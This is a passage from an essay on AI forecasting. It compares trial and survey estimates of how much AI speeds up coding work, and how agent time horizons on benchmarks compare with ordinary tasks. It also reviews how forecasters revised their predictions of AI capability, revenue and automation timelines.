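Using the survey instead of the trial thus brings the date forward by 20 months, though nothing about the AI has changed. The two also differ in more than user skill. Anthropic's staff were describing a newer model, and people tend to overestimate their own speed-up, as the developers in METR's first trial did. METR's second trial also lost some of its keenest users. A trial with people new to a tool will understate its benefit to practised users, and a survey of enthusiasts will overstate it for everyone else.

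A constant bias would affect the starting level but not the trend. If employees always reported twice the true value of uplift minus one, the doubling time would be the same. But users who are still learning can distort the trend as well. Anthropic's surveys imply that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. If staff learning to direct agents contributed a factor of two, the models would account for the remaining factor of six, which is a doubling time of 2.7 months. The learning would stop adding to the trend once everyone had caught up.

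The two surveys also questioned different kinds of people. The AI Futures Project notes that the first selected from the top 30 users of Claude Code. It reports a median for that survey but a geometric mean for the second. The forecasters allow for some of these problems. They adjusted the doubling time to about three and a half months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

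Benchmarks have the opposite problem from trials with novices, because experts write the tasks and set up the agent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon on large, easily checked software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a third to half of METR's. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. With these ratios, the horizon would be about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on a company's ordinary work.

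Part of this difference probably comes from what the user provides. A task that is easy to check comes with a clear statement of what counts as done, and often with tests that let the agent find its own mistakes. On an ordinary task, an engineer has to supply both. Agents may also have had more practice on tasks with automatic tests, which would explain some of the difference. A forecaster who takes the longest horizon as a guide to office work assumes that someone will write the task statement and the tests.

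Counting activity can also mislead. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research argues that this hadn't happened by the deadline and that the share of code is a poor measure. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed in autumn 2025, yet they reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

### What forecasters say they got wrong

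If forecasters had routinely ignored the time users need to learn, their predictions of everyday use should have been too high, and some were. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 exchange, three forecasters gave their medians for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch said 40. A reader who later reviewed the exchange found Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 somewhat too aggressive, but judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

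In a later discussion, another forecaster told Kokotajlo that non-programmers had used AI much less than expected. The forecaster had thought that a ready-made agent that could book flights and restaurants and do simple shopping would arrive before AI could do coding tasks that take a person more than an hour, but the coding ability came first. Kokotajlo replied that he had not expected such agents until about 2026.

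Lack of skill probably doesn't explain that mistake. The disappointed forecaster followed AI closely and still couldn't find an agent worth using, so the agents themselves were too weak for errands. The participants mostly blamed unreliability and the risk of letting an agent act alone. Some expected this to delay AI's real-world effects by one to five years, others by as much as one or two decades, and none tried to separate out the time users would need to learn.

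Errors in forecasting capability have instead been underestimates. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

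Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a month-long software project is mostly a bundle of smaller jobs, so an agent that can do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size if something divides up the work. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. With such agents, most of the remaining work would be delegation, and whether that requires a skilled person depends on whether one agent can manage others. Cotra thinks having agents manage agents won't fully succeed but might work surprisingly well.

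Redwood Research admits to a similar underestimate. Its forecast put the time horizon on easily checked tasks at about four times METR's figure, but the real ratio was nearer 20. The error was in how much further models could go when the goal was clear and the result easy to test, not in how strong they were on average.

Forecasts of revenue and use have also been too low recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares what happened with 18 months of predictions, including those of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

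| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on growth and jobs | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

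Forecasters overestimated what a given level of AI capability would do for the economy in the short run. They predicted small economic effects from modest AI, and the effects were small even though AI became much stronger than they expected. Revenue and AI-assisted work didn't fall short of forecasts, but because the models were stronger, this doesn't show that forecasters allowed enough for users' lack of skill. That lack of skill may be one reason for the overestimate. Other possible reasons are that firms are slow to change and that solving hard mathematics problems adds little to the output of an ordinary office.

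The AI Futures Project's record on uplift shows that a single measurement is weak evidence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Uplift was far behind the other measures in August. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Researchers can't have become that much more skilled in three months, so much of the change must come from better models and a better estimate.

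Revisions to a forecast can be larger than any likely allowance for user skill. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it had reached November 2027. That is a shift of about two years in under a year, whereas a user who gets only a quarter of an agent's value lags 12 months behind.

How long forecasters will need the allowance depends on the same dates. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Instructing and checking agents is white-collar work, so if such an AI does arrive by then, the typical office worker's skill may matter for little more than a year. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which would give her 14 years.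 A forecaster who shares Erdil's view therefore has good reason to study how quickly people learn to use agents, though one who shares Kokotajlo's might reasonably ignore it except when predicting the next year or two.
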